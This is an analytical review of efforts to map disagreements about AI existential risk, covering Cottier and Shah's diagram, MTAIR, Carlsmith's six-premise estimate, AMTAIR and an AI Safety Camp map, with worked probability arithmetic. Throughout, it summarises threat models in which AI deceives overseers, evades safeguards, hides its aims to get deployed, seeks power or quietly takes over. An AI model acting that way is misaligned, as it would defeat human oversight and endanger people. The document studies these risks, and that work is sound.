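For *The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis*, Saletta, Kruger and colleagues (2020) read the chat logs of 34 trainee analysts using the platform. The trainees worked in two teams to decide what to do with four suspects after a fictional bombing. They tested their hypotheses largely by telling each other short stories about what a suspect might have done and why, then checking whether the evidence fitted. The co-authors included Van Gelder and Robert Horn, who had made the large printed maps of the 1990s. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the trainees would have reached better decisions with a map.

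## Diagrams of the hypotheses behind AI-risk disagreements

None of these experiments involved the debate over AI risk. The only evidence from that debate is case reports, which consist of a handful of maps, their makers' descriptions of them, and some evidence of what readers did next. The earliest map is an argument map of one book. Most of the later ones are hypothesis maps, which show disputed hypotheses and how belief in one affects belief in others, but don't set out full arguments.

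### A map of one book

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) uses Argdown to reconstruct the central argument of Bostrom's book. Betz dated the map 23 April 2017, four days before the first meeting of a seminar on the future of AI at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In the slides for that meeting, *Computer Science meets Philosophy*, Koch (2017) assigned Bostrom's book as the text and told some students to present an analysis of an argument.

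The map's main thesis is that an explosion in machine intelligence could plausibly end in human extinction by default. The main argument for this is that a superintelligent system would probably take control of all resources on Earth. That argument is based partly on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, the latter of which Müller and Cannon left out of their version.

The most useful part of the map shows how two people could agree about the danger and still draw opposite conclusions about policy. The extinction thesis supports slowing down the development of superintelligence, but it also supports the first premise of an argument against slowing down. According to that argument, the risks are so great that society needs a long time to prepare, and it will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way.

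The map includes no objections to the extinction thesis itself. Betz was reconstructing only Bostrom's case, so the map cannot show where Bostrom's critics disagree with him.

### Cottier and Shah's diagram

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped disagreements about AI alignment to help researchers identify them and discuss them more productively. Most of the boxes in their diagram hold disputed questions, such as whether current machine-learning methods will scale up to human-level AI. Arrows connect these questions to each other, to possible disasters and to research approaches.

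Cottier and Shah worked out their selection criteria in hindsight. A hypothesis had to be closely connected to the danger of AI systems working against humans, and someone had to have explained it well enough for the two of them to find it plausible. They left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, including the orthogonality thesis. The diagram therefore doesn't include Müller and Cannon's objection, which concerns how that thesis combines with another premise. Because the diagram covers disagreements among people who already take the risk seriously, it may omit an outsider's main doubt.

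The arrows leaving a question are labelled Yes, No or Defer, sometimes with a short reason. Giving that answer makes whatever the arrow points to more or less believable, without proving or disproving it. For example, if an AI built as a single agent with its own goals would be more efficient than a collection of specialised tools, that is a reason to expect someone to build the agent, but people might still judge it too dangerous and build the tools instead. A full argument map would need a co-premise about what people will choose to build. Leaving it out makes the diagram easier to draw but harder to check. Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow an arrow blindly if they disagree with the reason beside it.

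One path starts from the question of whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a unitary agent that pursues its goals without limit. Cottier and Shah define AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

Someone who answers yes has reason to worry about a superintelligence that resists correction. Such a system might deceive its overseers or get around each safeguard, so people could easily fail to see a catastrophe coming. If a single mistake could be fatal, researchers would naturally seek something close to a proof that the system will do what its overseers intend. Cottier and Shah associate this view most with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

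Someone who answers no might expect "comprehensive AI services" instead, a broad collection of specialised systems that together have superintelligent abilities. Failures would then be easier to notice, which favours monitoring the systems and correcting course along the way. People who think the concept of agency is too unclear for either answer can choose "defer", and they have a reason to clarify the concept first.

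Cottier and Shah call this question a strong crux. Two researchers who argue about whether proofs or trial and error deserve more effort may disagree because they expect different kinds of machine. Noticing this would help them more than arguing about the research approaches directly.

A commenter objected that the diagram was almost entirely technical. It left out misuse, in which people do harm with an AI that follows their instructions, and the possibility that AI makes other dangers, such as nuclear war, more likely. It also left out non-technical influences on accidents, such as whether AI developers will be careful by default. Shah has argued that they probably will be, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Others reply that a developer would suffer only part of the harm from extinction and so has too little reason to prevent it. This dispute affects the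 diagram's conclusions, since correcting course along the way works only if developers do it.

One of the diagram's creators replied that its scope partly reflected personal interests and that too little had been written about misuse to support a similar map. The creator also agreed that how careful developers are was "a real crux" that belonged in an expanded version.

About thirty other forum posts and comments link to the diagram, so people have read it. The best record of someone trying to use it is from October 2021, when a reader who had tried to analyse technology companies with it reported that some obvious arrows seemed to be missing. For example, no arrow ran from comprehensive AI services to correcting course along the way. The reader began rebuilding the diagram as a network of probabilities, then stopped to ask whether it was still relevant to anyone's thinking and whether a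 newer version existed.

### The MTAIR map

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which Cottier had joined, had begun publishing a newer version of the map two months earlier. Its leaders were Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory funded the first year, while team members from elsewhere worked as volunteers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within the effective altruism movement, later supported the project. The team published a series of posts in 2021 and a report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, in 2022. Most of the posts describe a qualitative map, to which the team planned to add probabilities later.

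That map is a set of modules, most of which contain smaller maps. It starts with modules on computing hardware, neuroscience, other technical progress and the race to build advanced AI. Another early module collects analogies, such as human evolution, and general assumptions about intelligence. These modules feed into the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the project's term for the advanced AI whose arrival and consequences it models.

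The middle of the map covers takeoff, meaning how quickly and smoothly AI improves around the arrival of HLMI. It also covers mesa-optimisation, in which a training process produces a system that pursues a goal of its own. The usual analogy is natural selection, which shaped humans to reproduce but left them pursuing pleasure even when it does not lead to children. Other modules estimate what different kinds of safety research could achieve. The map ends in two kinds of catastrophe, one caused by misaligned HLMI and the other by loss of control.

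The team gives an example of a chain linking several debates. Whether HLMI will behave like an agent affects how plausible it is that HLMI will try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it could do either is a separate debate, and the answer partly determines whether takeoff could be very fast. A fast takeoff affects the chance of catastrophe because people would have less time to notice and fix mistakes. Someone who dismisses fast takeoff could use the chain to work out whether they doubt that AI will be an agent or doubt that an agent could improve itself.

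Cottier, Eth and Martin (2021) explain the end of the map in *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*. Misaligned HLMI requires that HLMI arrives, nobody aligns it beforehand and people cannot correct it afterwards. The first kind of catastrophe also requires a misaligned project to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition. Cottier and his co-authors are very uncertain how much power that takes. A project that outgrew the rest of the world economy would have enough, but they note that Napoleon built his Grande Armée while conquering Europe, not beforehand.

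The misaligned part of the project could be the people running it, even if the AI does what they want. In the loss-of-control scenario, no project gains a decisive advantage, and many AI systems gradually acquire influence. In one version, the systems serve their users well, but competition between those users destroys most of what people value. The map therefore includes misuse and at least one disaster without a technical fault, which partly addresses the objection to the 2019 diagram.

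Cottier and his co-authors admit that the logic is more binary than they think justified. For example, the map cannot represent a world where some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not, or one that recovers from a temporary loss of control. The module on whether HLMI will be a goal-maximising agent was still unfinished, and the series does not cover it. Cottier and Shah had called this question a strong crux in their smaller map.

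There is little sign that people used the map to settle disagreements. The index page for the series, Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), lists 26 comments on the Alignment Forum across its eight posts. Four posts had none, including the one on catastrophes, which are the model's main output. Comments are a crude measure of use, since the posts also appeared on LessWrong and people can use a map without writing about it. The map's clearest influence is on later modellers. The *Preface* to a thesis on AMTAIR, a project to automate such modelling, credits the MTAIR team with providing inspiration and a benchmark but calls their approach "arduously manual".

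### A guide that starts from objections

In 2023 Vael Gates and Lukas Trötzmüller released an interactive guide to arguments about AI safety. Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers, and Trötzmüller had interviewed 22 people in the effective altruism movement who doubted either the risk or the value of working on it. Most of the objections in the guide came from Gates's interviews. MTAIR had relied mainly on the literature and expert advice, so the guide was more likely than MTAIR to include doubts that safety specialists had stopped discussing.

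The guide has five chapters, on topics such as when generally capable AI will arrive and why AI systems don't always do what people want. Most chapters open with an argument, and readers say whether they agree. Those who disagree pick an objection, can read a counterargument, and then record whether they find it plausible. At the end, readers can compare their answers with the average visitor's.

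This is much easier to use than MTAIR's map, because readers see only the branch they choose. But they can't see how an answer to one question should affect the others, which is the purpose of a hypothesis map. The format is also one-sided, because it answers readers' objections but doesn't challenge their agreement. Gates and Trötzmüller worried that giving people only a few options, and then a lot of text disputing their choice, might make them more resistant. They did not report testing this.

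### The case that mapping fails

Scott Alexander, who awards grants through his blog Astral Codex Ten, always turns down proposals to map arguments. In his May 2026 post *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, Alexander (2026) says he has watched a dozen projects to improve debate fail. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) released a reading of the post that month.

His first complaint is that real disputes do not divide into premises and conclusions. For example, someone might say that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if that is true, showing that lockdowns are bad requires estimating the size of the harm and comparing it with the benefits. Someone who opposes lockdowns on civil-rights grounds could still call that comparison irrelevant. Adding boxes for all this makes the map unwieldy, and the map still looks like a logical proof when its conclusion should be a probability.

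The complaint applies to some maps more than others. Betz could reconstruct Bostrom's argument because Bostrom had set it out in a book, and even then Betz gave numbered premises for only one of the arguments. Cottier and Shah avoided the appearance of proof by using arrows to represent evidence. MTAIR planned to address the complaint by using probabilities.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) also provides evidence that public arguments about AI risk can be broken into premises. The study used language models to analyse nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's effects, typically with about five premises each. Two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them. However, the models assumed that speakers were being coherent and had to supply at least one unstated premise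 for 76% of the conclusions, so the method may have made some of the arguments look tidier than they were.

Alexander also argues that disputes rarely result from a factual error or a named fallacy, and the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues supports him. It compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning ones that would remain if the others were resolved. About 40% concerned causes and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned current facts, although current facts made up 39% of the premises. This is a reason to doubt maps designed to catch errors, but not Cottier and Shah's map, whose boxes mostly hold questions about causes and forecasts.

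The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. The existing maps include similar questions about takeoff and correcting course.

Alexander's own explanation of the AI-risk dispute is harder to map. In 2025 he took part in a panel on why people disagree about AI risk. The best answer the panel found was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust such arguments and rely on the observation that things rarely change very fast.

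MTAIR's module on analogies and general assumptions comes closest to covering this difference in how far people trust theory. But someone who distrusts theory will give different answers about takeoff, self-improvement and many other questions, so a single disagreement will look like many separate ones on the map. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues also has no category for how far to trust a kind of evidence. It sorts premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

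In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, Joyce replies on behalf of the Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public debates. Joyce had the language model Claude rewrite the reply in Alexander's style. Joyce answers the lockdown example by saying that the cascade of further questions is the argument map. The Society Library's map of the debate over California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant has 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence. It took about 8,000 hours of research and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. This shows that a map can have the detail Alexander asks for, but few projects could fund that much work. Joyce says the organisation now uses AI to build maps ten times as large. Joyce also accepts that most real disputes are ultimately about how much weight each kind of evidence deserves.

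In a December 2022 thread about why so few people on the Effective Altruism Forum used argument maps, one commenter thought that more mapping was unlikely to clarify AI safety because the obstacle was "Limits to Legibility". Legible reasoning is reasoning that a person can write down for others to check. A researcher's judgement may rest on years of experience with what tends to work, and their public arguments may explain it only partly. If so, refuting those arguments would do little to change the researcher's judgement.

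The existing maps are vulnerable to this objection. Cottier and Shah included only ideas that someone had explained well, which would exclude a hunch even if many experts shared it. Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinion. The same commenter preferred "double crux", in which two people question each other until they find a claim that would change both their minds. An interviewer or a partner can ask what lies behind an answer, as Gates could, but a finished diagram offers no way to do so. None of the defenders of mapping really answers the objection. At most, they could claim that a map helps people find where they can no longer give explicit reasons.

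Alexander's remaining objection is that the tools attract no users. People who post opinions online mostly want others to agree with them, and a formal map is a slow way to persuade anyone. Another commenter in the 2022 thread added that mapping is bad for careers, because nobody gets credit for restating a point already on the map. MTAIR received few comments, which fits this account.

Joyce answers that the maps are reference works for onlookers, such as a city council member who has to vote tomorrow and has not read the research, and not for the people arguing. Joyce lists a senator, OpenAI's policy team and a mediator working with cities among those who have asked for the Society Library's help. The organisation has also worked on AI safety, and Filmer (2023), in *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map*, passed on its request for papers and positions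 to include in a map of that debate.

This defence of the Society Library is reasonable, but it gives up the original aim of the AI-risk maps, which was to help researchers who disagree with each other. Giving up that aim may be wise. Koçak and colleagues also offer their method to observers, and note that when researchers brought opposing experts on AI risk together for months of structured discussion, the experts' views barely converged. It is also easier to test whether a map helps observers. Researchers could repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment with argument graphs on people new to the AI-risk debate, with half reading a map and half reading the same material as prose.

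## Maps that attach probabilities to AI-risk arguments

A hypothesis map can show that a claim affects the risk of a catastrophe, but not by how much. Two people might disagree about ten of its boxes when only one of those disagreements has much effect on their conclusions. If they both put a probability on every box, they can work out which one it is. But they need numbers for events that have never happened, and the calculation doesn't show whether a number was measured or guessed.

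### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides one route to catastrophe into six premises about the world before 2070. The argument concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would help. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that every premise is true.

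| Premise | Probability | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
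| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Putting a probability on each premise shows which disagreements most affect the final estimate. If two people accept the rest of the table but put the sixth premise at 95% and 100%, their totals differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. If they put the third at 40% and 80%, one total is twice the other. Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. A system that hid its aims would look attractive to deploy, but it would have to care about being deployed and avoid detection, and he did not know how common such systems would be.

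A reader in 2026 who is nearly sure of the first premise could replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to about 8%. Carlsmith's estimates for the later premises allow for decades of progress on safety, so a reader who expects these systems much sooner may also want to raise the probability of the third premise.

Carlsmith warned about this kind of dependence. To estimate the fifth premise, for example, people have to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and nobody has stopped them. If they picture today's world instead, they will probably choose too low a number. The number of steps can also bias the result, since people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total. As a check, Carlsmith shortened the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He considered this weak confirmation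 because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

The chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for power-seeking scenarios that break one of the premises. He did not count catastrophes from misuse, or from AI that fails without seeking power.

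His total ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in a note that gave no new figures for the separate premises. Later models have mostly kept his original premise figures.

### MTAIR's numerical model

The MTAIR team planned to add probabilities to its qualitative map by collecting experts' estimates for the disputed hypotheses. It would enter these into Analytica, a modelling program, and run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a value for each uncertain quantity and record the spread of results. Before asking for numbers, the team wanted to check that experts meant the same thing by terms such as HLMI. It devised a card-sorting exercise to do this, but at the time of the 2021 posts it had tried the exercise only on its own members. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*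 describes software that could accept probability estimates, but calls it an initial version.

The team's working demonstration, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), attached probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises, not to MTAIR's own map of takeoff, mesa-optimisation and safety research. Users could set the six probabilities with sliders and compare their result with those of AI safety researchers who had reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked. The reviewers' median total was about 9%. A few had no total because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the question.

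The team also fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise and simulated experts by drawing an answer from each distribution. In one run, half of the simulated experts put the risk below 1%, far below the real reviewers' median. This is probably partly because the model draws the six answers independently. The risk is the product of the six answers, so a single small answer makes it small, and six independent draws will often include one. A real reviewer who worries about one step is more likely to worry about the others too.

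A simpler case shows what is going on. Suppose a conclusion needs two premises, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two are unrelated, the product is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if both premises had simply been at 50%. If the two premises are always high or low together, the product is either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises to 41%. In general, for two uncertain probabilities x and y:

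E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E means the average and cov(x, y), the covariance, is positive when x and y tend to be high together.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum added uncertainty to each of Carlsmith's premises and concluded that the risk was lower than it had seemed. The MTAIR model reproduces this effect. As uncertainty grows, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changes, and decisions based on expected outcomes depend on the mean. If a model instead lists things that must all go right for humanity to survive, adding uncertainty makes catastrophe look more likely.

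Covariance is a more serious problem. Conditioning each premise on the earlier ones does not remove it, because a person who is too optimistic about one step is likely to be too optimistic about the next. The MTAIR team thought the covariances were probably not zero but left them out of the model.

To accommodate people who distrust detailed arguments about the future, the demonstration let users give some weight to an "outside view", based on considerations such as how earlier predictions of catastrophe or transformative technology had turned out. This option addresses the disagreement that Alexander's panel identified, over how far to trust theory, more directly than the qualitative map does. But the result then depends on the weight, and there is no obvious way to choose it. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested giving the outside view as much weight as Carlsmith's argument,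 which was more than it had by default.

They also found that the trillion-dollar stage fits some scenarios poorly, because an AI might gain power without first causing a trillion dollars of visible damage. It might take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, or people might hand it power by legitimate means.

The team cites a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off the Santa Barbara coast as evidence that models can bring opponents together. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. After they began working with a shared model, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. That is encouraging, but the parties were choosing between options for structures they could inspect. The team's example from AI is less hopeful. In a forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records at prediction)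 agreed with AI specialists on many numerical predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk.

### AMTAIR: from prose to a network

Turning a long argument into a model by hand can take days. Meyer's (2025) master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a prototype that uses a language model to do most of this work.

The language model reads a paper and writes its claims as an indented hierarchy, in a format adapted from Argdown. Causes are indented beneath their effects, so the indentation shows that one thing influences another, not that one claim is a reason to believe another. Software then lists questions about the probabilities the hierarchy needs, and the language model answers them from the text. For Carlsmith's report, the software listed over a hundred questions.

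The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram without loops in which each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In AMTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument, the decision to deploy a risky system depends on whether incentives are strong and whether the AI deceives people. That takes four numbers:

| | AI deceives | AI does not deceive |
|---|---|---|
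| Strong incentives | 90% | 75% |
| Weak incentives | 60% | 30% |

A network like this can include routes that a single chain leaves out, such as deployment despite weak incentives. But the table doubles with each additional yes-or-no cause. Carlsmith published six main probabilities, and where he gave no figure, the language model supplied a plausible one. A user who sees 75% in the finished network can't tell from the number alone whether Carlsmith or the model estimated it.

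Some of the figures are wrong. An excerpt from the Carlsmith network gives human disempowerment a probability of 20.8%, and gives disempowerment a 95% chance of leading to catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe should therefore be about 20%, but the excerpt gives 5%. The 20.8% probably comes from the wrong step in Carlsmith's chain, where it is the probability that the first three premises all hold. Disempowerment requires the first five, which have a joint probability of 5.4%.

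*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis, also misstates the estimates in Carlsmith's report, listing them as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. It puts the product of these figures at about 5%, but they multiply to 6.4%. Errors like these are easy to catch in a chain of six numbers, but in a network of a hundred, someone would have to check that every part agrees with the rest.

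The accuracy test was small. Two people experienced in formal logic independently mapped a different paper, on how near-term AI might add to existential risk. Their diagrams agreed almost perfectly on which factors influence which, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. For example, Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could turn the paper's statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" into any probability from 40% to 70%. Each person took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took under two minutes.

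That is mainly a test of whether people agree with each other. Meyer reports that AMTAIR found the main causal chain in Carlsmith's argument and that its probabilities fell within the range of human readings, but he gives no accuracy score and leaves a full evaluation to future work. The thesis's summary of results describes what such an evaluation "would likely reveal". The small test still supports one design choice, extracting the structure separately from the numbers, because readers can agree about the structure even when they are guessing at the numbers.

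Conclusions about policy also depend on guesses. In one example, Meyer supposes that mandatory safety certification would be 80–90% effective and lowers the chance that a misaligned system is in use from 70% to between 10% and 20%. The risk then falls from 5% to about 1.2%. The 70% is not one of Carlsmith's six estimates. A policymaker can also learn very little about certification from the calculation, since nearly all of the reduction comes from the assumption about how well certification would work.

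### The AI Safety Camp map

In May 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, released an interactive map that leaves the numbers to its users. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, wanted a structure that people with any view of AI could accept, so they built it from a rule of probability:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + P(not A) × P(E|not A)

E is the event that worries the user, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years. A is the set of worlds in which AI makes that event more likely. The map then applies the same rule again to divide A into smaller branches. It has four branching questions:

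- Does AI make the danger worse?
- If it does, does most of the danger come from a single AI or from several?
- If it comes from a single AI, does that AI have an internal model of the danger it is causing? A simple missile-detection system with the power to order a nuclear strike would not.
- If it has such a model, does it expect the danger to happen? A hostile superintelligence would, but an AI that had made a mistake would not.

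The team had assumed that a dangerous AI would want to cause harm. Drawing the last branch led them to think it much more likely than before that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI could cause a catastrophe by accident.

Two imaginary users, Ana and Ben, show how the calculations work. They need only the first question.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| P(E\|A) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| P(E\|not A) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
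| P(E) | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 25% | 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 7% |

The map's sensitivity analysis calculates how much a user's total changes as each input changes. For Ana, raising P(E|A) by one percentage point raises the total by 0.8 points, because 80% of her probability is on worlds where AI adds to the danger. Raising P(A) by one point adds only 0.25 points, the difference between her two conditional risks. Ben's total is most sensitive to P(E|not A), rising 0.6 points for each one-point increase. But he and Ana agree on that number, so it can't explain why they disagree.

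The crux analysis swaps one input at a time to explain the gap between Ana's total and Ben's. If Ana adopts Ben's P(E|A), her total falls from 25% to 9%, a shift of 16 points. If she adopts his P(A) instead, it falls to 15%, a shift of 10 points. The shifts add up to 26 points, although the gap between her total and Ben's is only 18.

The separate shifts add up to too much because the two inputs are multiplied together, and each shift is calculated with Ana's other number still high. Once she has accepted Ben's P(E|A), the AI worlds are much less dangerous, so also accepting his P(A) lowers her total by only another 2 points, from 9% to 7%. The separate shifts count the remaining 8 points twice.

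Adopting Ana's P(E|A) would raise Ben's total by 8 points and adopting her P(A) would raise it by 2, which leaves 8 points of their 18-point difference unexplained. The map sensibly shows both people's shifts, since neither set is the right one. In this example, averaging the two sets gives 12 points for P(E|A) and 6 for P(A), which add up to the full 18. P(E|A) has the larger shift in both sets and in the average, so Ana and Ben should first discuss how dangerous the AI worlds are.

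Two people can also end up further apart after agreeing on one input. If Ana were more pessimistic than Ben about everything except one branch, adopting his number for that branch would make her even more pessimistic. The map shows these cases with a bar that points the other way.

Readers objected that the branches left out the questions they cared about most. One reader listed the speed of takeoff, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take the risk of extinction seriously. Another thought the questions about what the AI knows and expects were irrelevant to the forecast, and that the chance of a strong treaty banning dangerous development mattered far more.

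The team replied that "AI" also covers old-fashioned systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and that a system that doesn't understand what it is doing poses a different kind of danger. They added that a structure meant for everyone will have parts that seem meaningless to some people and essential to others. They also pointed out that users can change the time frame. That helps people who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, but not those who disagree about how fast it will improve after that.

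The omissions do not make the arithmetic wrong, because a user's P(E|A) already reflects any views about treaties or takeoff. But the map cannot show those views. Suppose Ana and Ben both think that, in the AI worlds, the risk is 35% without a treaty and 5% with one. Ana gives a treaty one chance in six, and Ben gives it five in six. Their values of P(E|A) are then 0.3 and 0.1, as before. Their disagreement about P(E|A) comes entirely from how likely they think a treaty is, yet the map would show only that they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Crux analysis would miss the treaty question because it can find cruxes only among the questions on the map.

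The team had considered human policy in an earlier tree, which a participant describes in *Are we locked into p(doom)*. Its "external environment" branch included a question about whether policy would favour AI development. That branch had only two questions, compared with about a dozen in the branch on what AI models can do.

A second post, also called *We made a map of the doom debate*, goes through the branches in detail and describes those on the same level as both independent and mutually exclusive. In probability theory, two possible events cannot be both, because if they are mutually exclusive, learning that one has happened rules out the other. Of the two properties, exclusivity matters here because it stops the map from counting the same catastrophe twice.

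To discourage false precision, the map lets users enter ranges. If Ana put P(A) between 0.7 and 0.9 and P(E|A) between 0.2 and 0.4, the "worst case" setting would give a total from 15.5% to 36.5%. Herrington and colleagues generally recommend another setting, which draws the inputs independently and usually gives a narrower range. That range will be too narrow if Ana's errors tend to go in the same direction. The map also comes with sample worldviews for prominent people, but a language model estimated these from public statements, so the differences between two of them may not match the differences between the people.

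### Conditional trees

Many of the branches on these maps are hard to check even in hindsight. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 work on conditional trees instead used branches based on events that could happen well before 2100. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports that experts chose these events, then estimated the risk of extinction if each one happened and if it did not. The resulting questions were nine times as informative as standard questions on forecasting platforms.

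One question was whether there would be a warning shot by 2050, meaning an alarming case of an AI system seeking power. The experts gave this a 54% chance. They put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 23.4% if there was a warning shot and 10.5% if there was not. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average close to the 17% they had started with. Ana and Ben could use the same question to find out whether they expect the same evidence to change their minds, and by 2050 they would know whether a warning shot had happened.

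Carlsmith counted warning shots among his reasons for hope, because they might persuade people to act in time. But a warning shot would also be evidence that AI systems do seek power, and the direction of the change suggests that these experts gave that evidence more weight.
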